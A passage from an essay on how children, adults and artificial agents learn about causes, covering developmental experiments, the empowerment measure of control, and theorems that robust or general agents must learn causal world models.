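Children aged three and a half to five and a half chose from three pictures of how the toy might work. Each child did this twice with different gears, so a child who guessed would have about an 11% chance of being right both times. In the three groups that saw all the evidence, between 55% and 60% of the children were right both times.

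A fourth group of 16 children saw the same gear movements but could not see the switch. They did no better than chance. This was the right response, since a gear might be still because the other gear was missing or because the switch was off. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the other children had relied on how the gears looked.

The children found it harder to predict from a picture what the gears would do. Schulz and colleagues showed 16 children pictures of how the toy worked and asked what each gear would do alone. The children did better than chance on most of the pictures, but only 12% were right about all four.

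In a last experiment, 40 children played with the toy by themselves or in pairs. Half of those playing alone tested each gear separately at some point, as did every pair trying to work out a toy in which one gear turned the other. But only 7 of the 18 children who produced complete evidence for such a toy chose the right picture, while 10 thought each gear turned by itself. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the children expected two identical gears to work in the same way.

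Preschoolers can use interventions to find out which of two things causes the other, at least when an adult chooses the interventions and the toy they are studying always behaves the same way. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what children do when a cause works only some of the time.

### Two-year-olds who know what comes next

Younger children can apparently learn to predict an event without then trying to bring it about. Yiu and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Gopnik in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against two blocks in turn. A light came on only when the car hit one of the blocks. When asked to make the light come on, the children pushed the car against that block. Other two-year-olds saw the same events, except that the car moved by itself. They looked towards the light at the right moment, so they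 had apparently learned when to expect it, but they did not push the car to make it come on.

In 2010, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found a similar gap with a block that slid along by itself and a toy that then lit up. Children of about two looked to the toy when the block moved, but only children of almost four tried moving the block to make the toy work. The two-year-olds did try this when a person moved the block, when the objects touched, or when the experimenter described what happened in causal language.

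Copying can't be the whole explanation, even though toddlers do copy people and a car that moves by itself gives them nobody to copy. The children who saw the hand push the car against both blocks chose the one that worked. In Bonawitz's experiments, hearing causal language was enough to make toddlers act, even though nobody had shown them what to do.

The toddlers may instead have been right to hesitate. A car that starts moving by itself must have some hidden cause, and the same cause might turn on the light. A person's decision to push the car is less likely to be connected to the light in some other way. Seeing someone push the car is therefore more like seeing an experiment than a survey. On this reading, the two-year-olds have a stricter standard of evidence than the four-year-olds, not a poorer idea of what a cause is. But that wouldn't explain why a few causal words make such a difference,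 unless the children took them as testimony from an adult who knew.

### From one's own actions to causes without an actor

Woodward has suggested an order in which causal understanding might develop, and Gopnik, and Yiu and colleagues, have adopted it for both evolution and childhood. An animal first learns what its own actions achieve, for example that pressing a lever brings food. Almost all intelligent animals can do this. Next comes learning from what others do. A child who sees someone open a jar by twisting the lid can do the same. Finally, people recognize that the same relation can hold when nobody acts, for example that wind can bring down apples by shaking a branch, just as a person can.

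The last step matters most for control. An animal that has only seen the wind bring down apples can use this knowledge only if it realizes that it could get the same effect by shaking the branch. The two-year-olds who watched the self-moving car seem not to have taken this step, at least not without help.

The order is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Yiu and colleagues' examples of the first two steps come from different tasks and often different species. The toddler experiments compare only the second step with the third. In one experiment, chimpanzees learned a sequence of causes by watching and then chose the right button on their first attempt, which suggests that humans are not the only animals that can learn this way.

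Even if children learn about causes in this order, it doesn't follow that causes depend on agents, just as arithmetic isn't about fingers even though many children learn to count on them. The toddler studies give some support to Menzies and Price's claim that people have an early and direct experience of bringing things about. They don't support the further claim that this experience defines causation, since four-year-olds apply the same idea where nobody is acting.

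### Seeing one thing push another

Collisions pose the most serious challenge to Woodward's order. In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people simple moving shapes. One square slid up to another and stopped, and the second moved off. People said they could see the first square launch the second, even though they knew both were only shapes.

White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, repeated Michotte's experiments in a registered replication, a study whose methods are fixed and reviewed in advance. Some results differed from Michotte's. In particular, delaying the second object's movement had different effects from those he reported. White also found that impressions of pulling, and of one object carrying another along, were more important than earlier researchers had recognized.

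Infants seem to have something like these impressions long before they can reason about a toy car. In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of one object launching another until they lost interest, then played it backwards. Other infants saw the same sequence with a film that had a pause between the two movements, which looks less like a collision. Reversing either film changes the direction of movement, but reversing the launching film also switches which object pushes and which is pushed. The infants who had seen the launching film regained more interest than the others.

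This suggests that six-month-olds can tell the object that pushes from the one that is pushed without having acted on either. An interventionist can reply that an infant may recognize a collision without knowing what would happen if someone stopped the first object. But the finding makes it unlikely that all causal understanding comes from action, and Gopnik treats collisions as a partial exception, as do Yiu and colleagues.

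Recognizing pushing in collisions may help with a problem that the circularity charge left open, which is that learning from an experiment requires some causal knowledge to start with. Infants who can recognize pushing would have some of that knowledge without an earlier experiment.

Michotte's squares also show that people can see one thing cause another when it doesn't. On a screen, a program or mechanism moves the second square. If someone erased the first square, the second would normally move just the same, so the launching is an illusion. People's impression of a cause therefore doesn't come from testing what an intervention would do, but such a test is a good way to find out whether the impression is correct.

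### Judgments that don't fit

When people reason about causal graphs, they often violate the causal Markov condition. In 2005, Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about invented categories in which one feature caused several others. Even when people knew that the cause was present, they judged one effect more likely if another was present, as if a low barometer reading were further evidence of a storm when they already knew the air pressure.

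These people may have been reasoning correctly about a different graph. If one effect is missing although its cause is present, something may have gone wrong that would also prevent the others. Adding such a hidden factor to the graph would make the judgments agree with the causal Markov condition. But one can explain almost any pattern of answers by adding enough hidden factors. In any case, the condition and the interventionist definition are separate claims, and Cartwright disputes the argument that links them. Someone could violate the condition in these tasks and still know that moving the needle won't bring a storm.

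Other judgments bear more directly on the definition. Schulz and colleagues point out that evidence from interventions doesn't explain why children think the insides of things matter more than their outsides, or why people expect something to pass from cause to effect. This expectation influences which events adults call causes. Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman gave people an example in which Frank kicks a ball towards a window. Sam, who is standing in the way, steps aside, and the ball breaks the window. Most people say Frank caused the window to break, but few say Sam did.

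The window would have survived if Sam had stayed put, so by the interventionist test Sam's stepping aside was a cause too. This is a case of double prevention, like the theft of the smoke-alarm battery. Tania Lombrozo found in 2010 that people are more willing to call such an event a cause when somebody intended the result than when it was an accident, even though an intervention would have made the same difference in both cases.

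If interventionism were a theory of how people use the word "cause", these findings would count heavily against it. Woodward can allow that people also care about physical contact and intentions, because neither changes what would have happened if Sam had stayed. But an interventionist who appeals to ordinary judgment about the gardener and the plant can't dismiss it when it conflicts with the theory. A better defence is that the test gives useful answers even where the word "cause" sounds wrong, since anyone who wanted to save the window could have done so by keeping Sam where he was.

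## Does seeking control lead to causal knowledge?

Toddlers learn about causes more easily when they see a person make something happen. Gopnik suspects that this is because children look for things they can control, and that looking for control is a way of learning about causes. To make the idea precise, Gopnik borrowed a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in research on artificial agents.

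### Measuring control in bits

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that an agent can achieve between its actions, A, and what follows them, S:

Empowerment = max I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about what will follow, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. For the devices below, choosing every setting equally often achieves it:

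| Device | H(S) | H(S \| A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Switch that does the opposite one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Dial with eight levels of brightness | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Dial that picks one of eight levels at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |

An agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

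Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, so someone who never touches the dial still has 3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress this in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject. Empowerment also depends on where the agent is. Someone on a tiled floor who can stay put or step in any of four directions can reach five tiles, so their empowerment is 2.3 bits. In a corner they can reach only three tiles, which gives 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid corners.

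The formula has to use causal probabilities, P(s | do(a)), rather than P(s | a). People carry umbrellas mainly when rain is likely, so there is mutual information between umbrellas and rain, but carrying an umbrella gives nobody empowerment over the weather. Explaining what causation is in terms of empowerment would therefore be circular, though empowerment might still explain how people learn about causes.

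### Gopnik's two-way claim

Gopnik claims that an agent who learns an accurate causal model of the world will "necessarily" gain empowerment, and that gaining empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if the agent can't state that model. If the interventionist definition is right, looking for actions that reliably change outcomes should be a good way to find causes.

The claim would help with two difficulties in the theory that children learn causal Bayesian networks. Even five variables allow far too many graphs for a child to compare, and the theory has explained little about which experiments a child will choose. A child who looked for actions with varied and reliable effects could find one causal link at a time and combine them later. Curiosity alone might not work as well, because an agent that seeks novelty can get stuck watching television static, where every frame is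 new. An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch static, because its actions don't affect which pattern comes next.

"Necessarily" is too strong, however. Suppose a hotel guest faces three unlabelled switches for three lamps. The guest can produce eight combinations of light, or 3 bits, both before and after learning which switch works which lamp. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of an agent's situation and leave out the agent's model of it. One could repair the claim by counting only outcomes that an agent can bring about on purpose. The guest would then start with 1 bit, because the only combinations they can be sure of producing are all the lamps on and all the lamps off. Learning which switch works which lamp would raise this to 3 bits, because the guest could then produce any of the eight combinations on purpose.

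Even so, some causal knowledge gives no control. Knowing that the moon causes the tides doesn't let anyone change them. Gopnik replies that the interventions may be theoretical, but then the control is theoretical too. Knowing about tides helps a sailor decide when to leave harbour, but a table of tide times would help just as much. Someone who discovers that a lift button does nothing has a better causal model, but no more control over the lift.

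An agent can also have control without much causal knowledge. Suppose that 70% of patients recover if a doctor gives them a certain pill and 50% recover otherwise, entirely because being treated cheers them up. The doctor's empowerment over recovery is about 0.03 bits, and it would be the same if the chemical in the pill caused the whole difference. The doctor can learn that handing over pills helps patients, but not whether the chemical contributes anything. Somebody who wanted information would have a reason to run a trial with dummy pills, which would settle this. But an agent that wanted only control over recovery would not, because a dummy pill can't produce any recovery rate that the doctor can't produce already.

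Gaining control doesn't always improve a person's causal model, either. Someone who inherits a fortune can deliberately bring about many things they couldn't before, without having learned anything about causes.

It is more plausible that people who seek control *tend* to learn about causes, and that people who know about causes tend to have more control. Experiments are needed to test both claims.

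### Babies and mobiles

In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier used ribbons to connect babies' feet to the mobiles above their cots, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In other studies, babies could move a mobile or turn on a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow.

Yiu and colleagues argue that these babies found control rewarding, not the sight of the mobile. The babies kept kicking or turning their heads after they stopped watching, except for a brief glance to check that the mobile still worked. They smiled and cooed when their own movements made it move, but not when it moved independently of them. In a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move would have no reason to stop kicking, but by stopping,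 a baby can find out whether it moves without a kick.

A baby who wanted information would also have reason to keep still, so we can't tell from this behaviour whether the babies wanted control or information. Like the doctor with the pills, a baby can also control the result without knowing how the action produces it, so the baby doesn't need to know about the ribbon.

### The star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. The participants watched a narrator on a screen drop stars into three machines, each of which had a large, a medium and a small slot. The machines changed the size of the stars:

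| Machine | What came out | Mutual information between slot and size |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | A big star from the large slot, a medium one from the medium slot, a small one from the small slot | 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) |
| Constant | The same size from every slot (big for some participants, medium for others) | 0 |
| Random | Any size from any slot | 0 |

Yiu and colleagues describe the constant machine as controllable but not variable, and the random machine as variable but not controllable. However, both give zero bits of empowerment. The size of a star from the constant machine is certain, so the slot can't reduce uncertainty about it, and the slot doesn't affect the size of a star from the random machine. If we also count leaving a machine unused as an action, the matching machine gives 2 bits and the other two give 1 bit each. So a preference between the constant and random machines can't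 come from a desire for empowerment.

Yiu and colleagues then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants to make particular things. Some of these were light bulbs, although nobody had seen the machines change the brightness of anything. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Task | Children | Adults | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an extra-small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
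| Make nine hats in three sizes | 56% | 87% | 22% |
| Make a bright bulb (constant machine makes big things) | 72% | 77% | 42% |
| Make a bright bulb (constant machine makes medium things) | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Make a dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

Both groups had learned what the slots did and could apply that knowledge to new objects. But the experimenters had told them what to make, and anyone who wants a small hat will choose the slot most likely to produce one, whether or not they want control for its own sake.

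A better test came at the end, when participants chose a machine to keep. For work, meaning to make new things, 49% of children chose the matching machine, 31% the constant one and 20% the random one. Among adults, 75% chose the matching machine. The paper reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine, but that would bring the total above 100%. Its test statistics imply that 8 of the 120 adults chose it, or 6.7%, which leaves 18% for the constant machine.

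For play, 59% of adults still chose the matching machine, but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups were more likely to choose the random machine for play than for work. The children's choices are a problem for the view that children seek control for its own sake, since one would most expect them to do so in play. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information. But once a child realizes that a machine is random, there is nothing more to learn from it, so perhaps the children just liked surprises.

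In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out two machines for themselves. On one machine, the slot determined a star's brightness, while its size varied at random. On the other, the slot determined size, and brightness was random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the right slot on the right machine. For an extra-bright star, 42% of children and 70% of adults did so. Chance was 13% in both cases. When participants had to make hats of a given size or bulbs of a given brightness, 53–59% of children and 58–77% of adults were right, compared with 17% by chance. When choosing a machine to keep, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine to make bigger things, and 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine to make brighter things.

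Both machines have 1.58 bits of mutual information between slot and star, so an agent that cared only about the total amount of information would have no reason to prefer either. The participants must have known *which* feature each machine let them control. This is causal knowledge in the interventionist sense, but the machines made it easy to acquire. Nothing else influenced both the choice of slot and the star that came out, so every reliable correlation between them was causal. The studies don't show how well people would learn what they control when there is a confounder, or in a case like the doctor's pills.

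### Control compared with curiosity

In 2023, Brändle and colleagues studied how adults explore a video game in which players combine objects to create new ones. According to Yiu and colleagues, Brändle's team measured empowerment by whether players made objects that would be useful for creating more objects, and this measure described the players' exploration well. It reflects whether players kept their options open, but doesn't test whether they learned any causes.

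Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, did test this. They compared empowerment with information gain (how much an action should reduce uncertainty) and entropy (how evenly people spread their choices). In the first experiment, 40 adults spent up to ten minutes combining coloured elements in a virtual pot. Under a hidden rule, the element with the larger quantity took on the colour of the other. They then predicted the results of twelve new combinations. In the second experiment, another 40 adults built objects and tested them on a blicket detector, which went off 80% of the time if an object had all the right features and 20% otherwise.

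The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each measure changed the odds of choosing a test, and of being right afterwards:

| | Empowerment | Information gain | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a combination | × 1.49 | × 1.12 | × 1.10 |
| Predicting new combinations correctly | × 1.41 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Choosing an object to test | × 1.56 | × 1.36 | × 0.87 |
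| Judging correctly whether a feature mattered | × 2.10 | × 1.66 | No reliable effect |

Empowerment predicted success best throughout, but the first experiment didn't compare it fairly with information gain. Dai and Gopnik estimated information gain there from how rarely a participant had tried a combination before, and a new combination isn't always informative. In the second experiment, they properly calculated the reduction in uncertainty, and information gain also predicted success. The direction of causation is also unclear. Someone who has worked out the rule can choose combinations with more reliable results, so knowledge may have led to control rather than the reverse. That would still support the half of Gopnik's claim that causal knowledge leads to control.

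The usual measure of empowerment leaves out what an agent knows, as the case of the hotel guest shows. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) returns to this problem and defines representational empowerment as an agent's control over its own models. The actions are edits to a model, such as adding or removing an element, and the outcomes are the resulting models. To compare these models in practice, Dai and colleagues look at which goals the agent can achieve with each one.

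They gave 70 people a set of flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. At each step, participants chose which property to change and whether to see coarse, medium or fine readings of the results. Fine readings distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium readings 43% of the time, fine ones 38% and coarse ones 19%, and medium readings became more popular over the four tasks. Representational empowerment best predicted which readings people chose, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which property they changed.

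Dai and colleagues also ran simulations, in which they could assign a motive to each agent and see what it learned. They scored the agents' causal graphs from 0 to 1, with high scores for finding most of the true arrows and few false ones. When medium readings were the most useful, the average scores on new tasks were:

| What guided the agent's choices | Score |
|---|---|
| Representational empowerment for readings, ordinary empowerment for interventions | 0.70 |
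| Representational empowerment alone | 0.59 |
| Information gain alone | 0.38 |
| Chance | 0.37 |
| Ordinary empowerment alone | 0.12 |

Agents that sought only ordinary empowerment learned much less about causes than agents that acted at random. They always preferred the finest readings, however noisy, which distinguish the most outcomes. The scoring may partly explain this, since a full calculation of mutual information would penalize noise. But the result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that gaining control brings causal knowledge.

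Representational empowerment did much better, but it already rewards an agent for having models that help it achieve its goals, so the link with useful knowledge is partly built in. It also doesn't favour the most accurate model. Dai and colleagues conclude that people build causal models to reach goals rather than to represent the world as accurately as possible.

Engineers have also built artificial agents that seek both control and causal knowledge. The agents in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) learn a causal model, use it to seek empowerment, and then use the results to improve the model. In six test environments, they recovered causal structure better than agents using other causal methods. But their designers had given them a procedure for discovering causes, so they didn't have to learn causal structure by seeking control alone.

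### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

To see why, suppose an agent gets a point for each correct weather forecast. As before, storms come on 10% of days, but on 60% of days when the barometer is low. An agent that knows only this correlation will do well on ordinary days. Now suppose somebody pushes the needle down and tells the agent. If the agent still forecasts a storm, it will be right 10% of the time, whereas an agent that knows the needle doesn't affect the weather will forecast no storm and be right 90% of the time.

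Richens and Everitt's proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the barometer is always accurate, so that low pressure brings a storm 60% of the time. We tell the agent that a machine will lower the air pressure with probability q, and that otherwise another machine will prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.6q, which passes 0.5 when q passes 5/6, so an ideal agent will start to forecast storms at that point. If we see it switch there, we can calculate that low pressure brings a storm 60% of the time (0.5 ÷ (5/6) = 0.6), without looking at the weather. If the machine instead lowers only the barometer's needle, the agent will not forecast a storm at any value of q.

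With enough questions of this kind, one can recover every arrow and every probability among the variables that influence the agent's score. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are those where effects are finely balanced. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than ideal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

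The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could always make the same decision. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable, including ones it can't observe, without a period of trial and error, but it knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who has to judge immediately which of them are at most risk.

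The agent reveals only a single decision after each intervention, but from these decisions one can recover how variables that it never observes affect one another. The result therefore says more than that choosing well after interventions requires knowing what they do, which would be nearly trivial. In this respect the theorem goes well beyond the one in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and Everitt point out, what Conant and Ashby actually proved would allow a "model" that consists of doing the same thing in every situation.

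The theorem links control to causal knowledge more firmly than empowerment does. The doctor whose pills work only by cheering patients up doesn't need to know this as long as nothing changes. But if a nurse starts mixing the drug into patients' food without telling them, the doctor will expect a benefit that doesn't come. The theorem also covers causes nobody can control. For example, a captain who had to choose the right time to sail even after a change in the moon's pull would need to know that the moon's pull moves the tides.

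However, the theorem doesn't show that agents who seek control will find causal knowledge. If an agent's data fit two graphs equally well, the agent may learn the wrong one and then make bad decisions after some change. No person or animal copes with every possible change, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer changes will have learned less of the graph. "Learning a model" here means only that the agent's decisions contain the information in the model, not that the agent consults anything like a graph.

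*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions and extends it to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. In a shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), the agent must always choose the best action, and the investigator must already know which variables the action directly affects.

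Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals instead of new environments. They proved that an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result. They offer the agent a choice between two bets, for example that an action will succeed at most 20 times in 50 attempts or that it will succeed more often, and estimate the probability of success from its choices. If the true probability is 50% and the agent can perfectly achieve goals with up to 51 steps, the estimate will be wrong by at most 10 percentage points. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn these probabilities.

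But adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If two features always appear together, like the air pressure and the barometer's reading, an agent can plan perfectly by predicting both, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might interfere with one of them.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) showed that the result about goals also holds for agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. Such an agent must know roughly what each action would do, but need not know what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the result to agents that can't observe everything, and notes that if every state of the world looks the same to an agent, its decisions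 can't reveal how the states differ.

### Learning causes from text

Language models learn mainly from text, and Yiu and colleagues describe their ability to learn and reason about causes as very limited. But the evidence they cite dates from 2021 to 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. Richens and Everitt note that models were already getting the best results on some tests of causal reasoning by 2023, although researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. Models can learn more than correlations from text, because people write about what happened when they intervened, for example by putting out a fire or stopping a drug. Newer systems can also try things out. In Dai and colleagues' last experiment, a language model proposed rules about what actions do in two simple computer games, and the system tested these rules by acting and kept those that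 helped it reach more goals. It then succeeded in 47% and 48% of attempts at new levels of the two games, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every rule that seemed reliable. This shows that a language model can help to build knowledge that supports effective action, but since the system learned partly by acting, it doesn't show how much text alone can teach.
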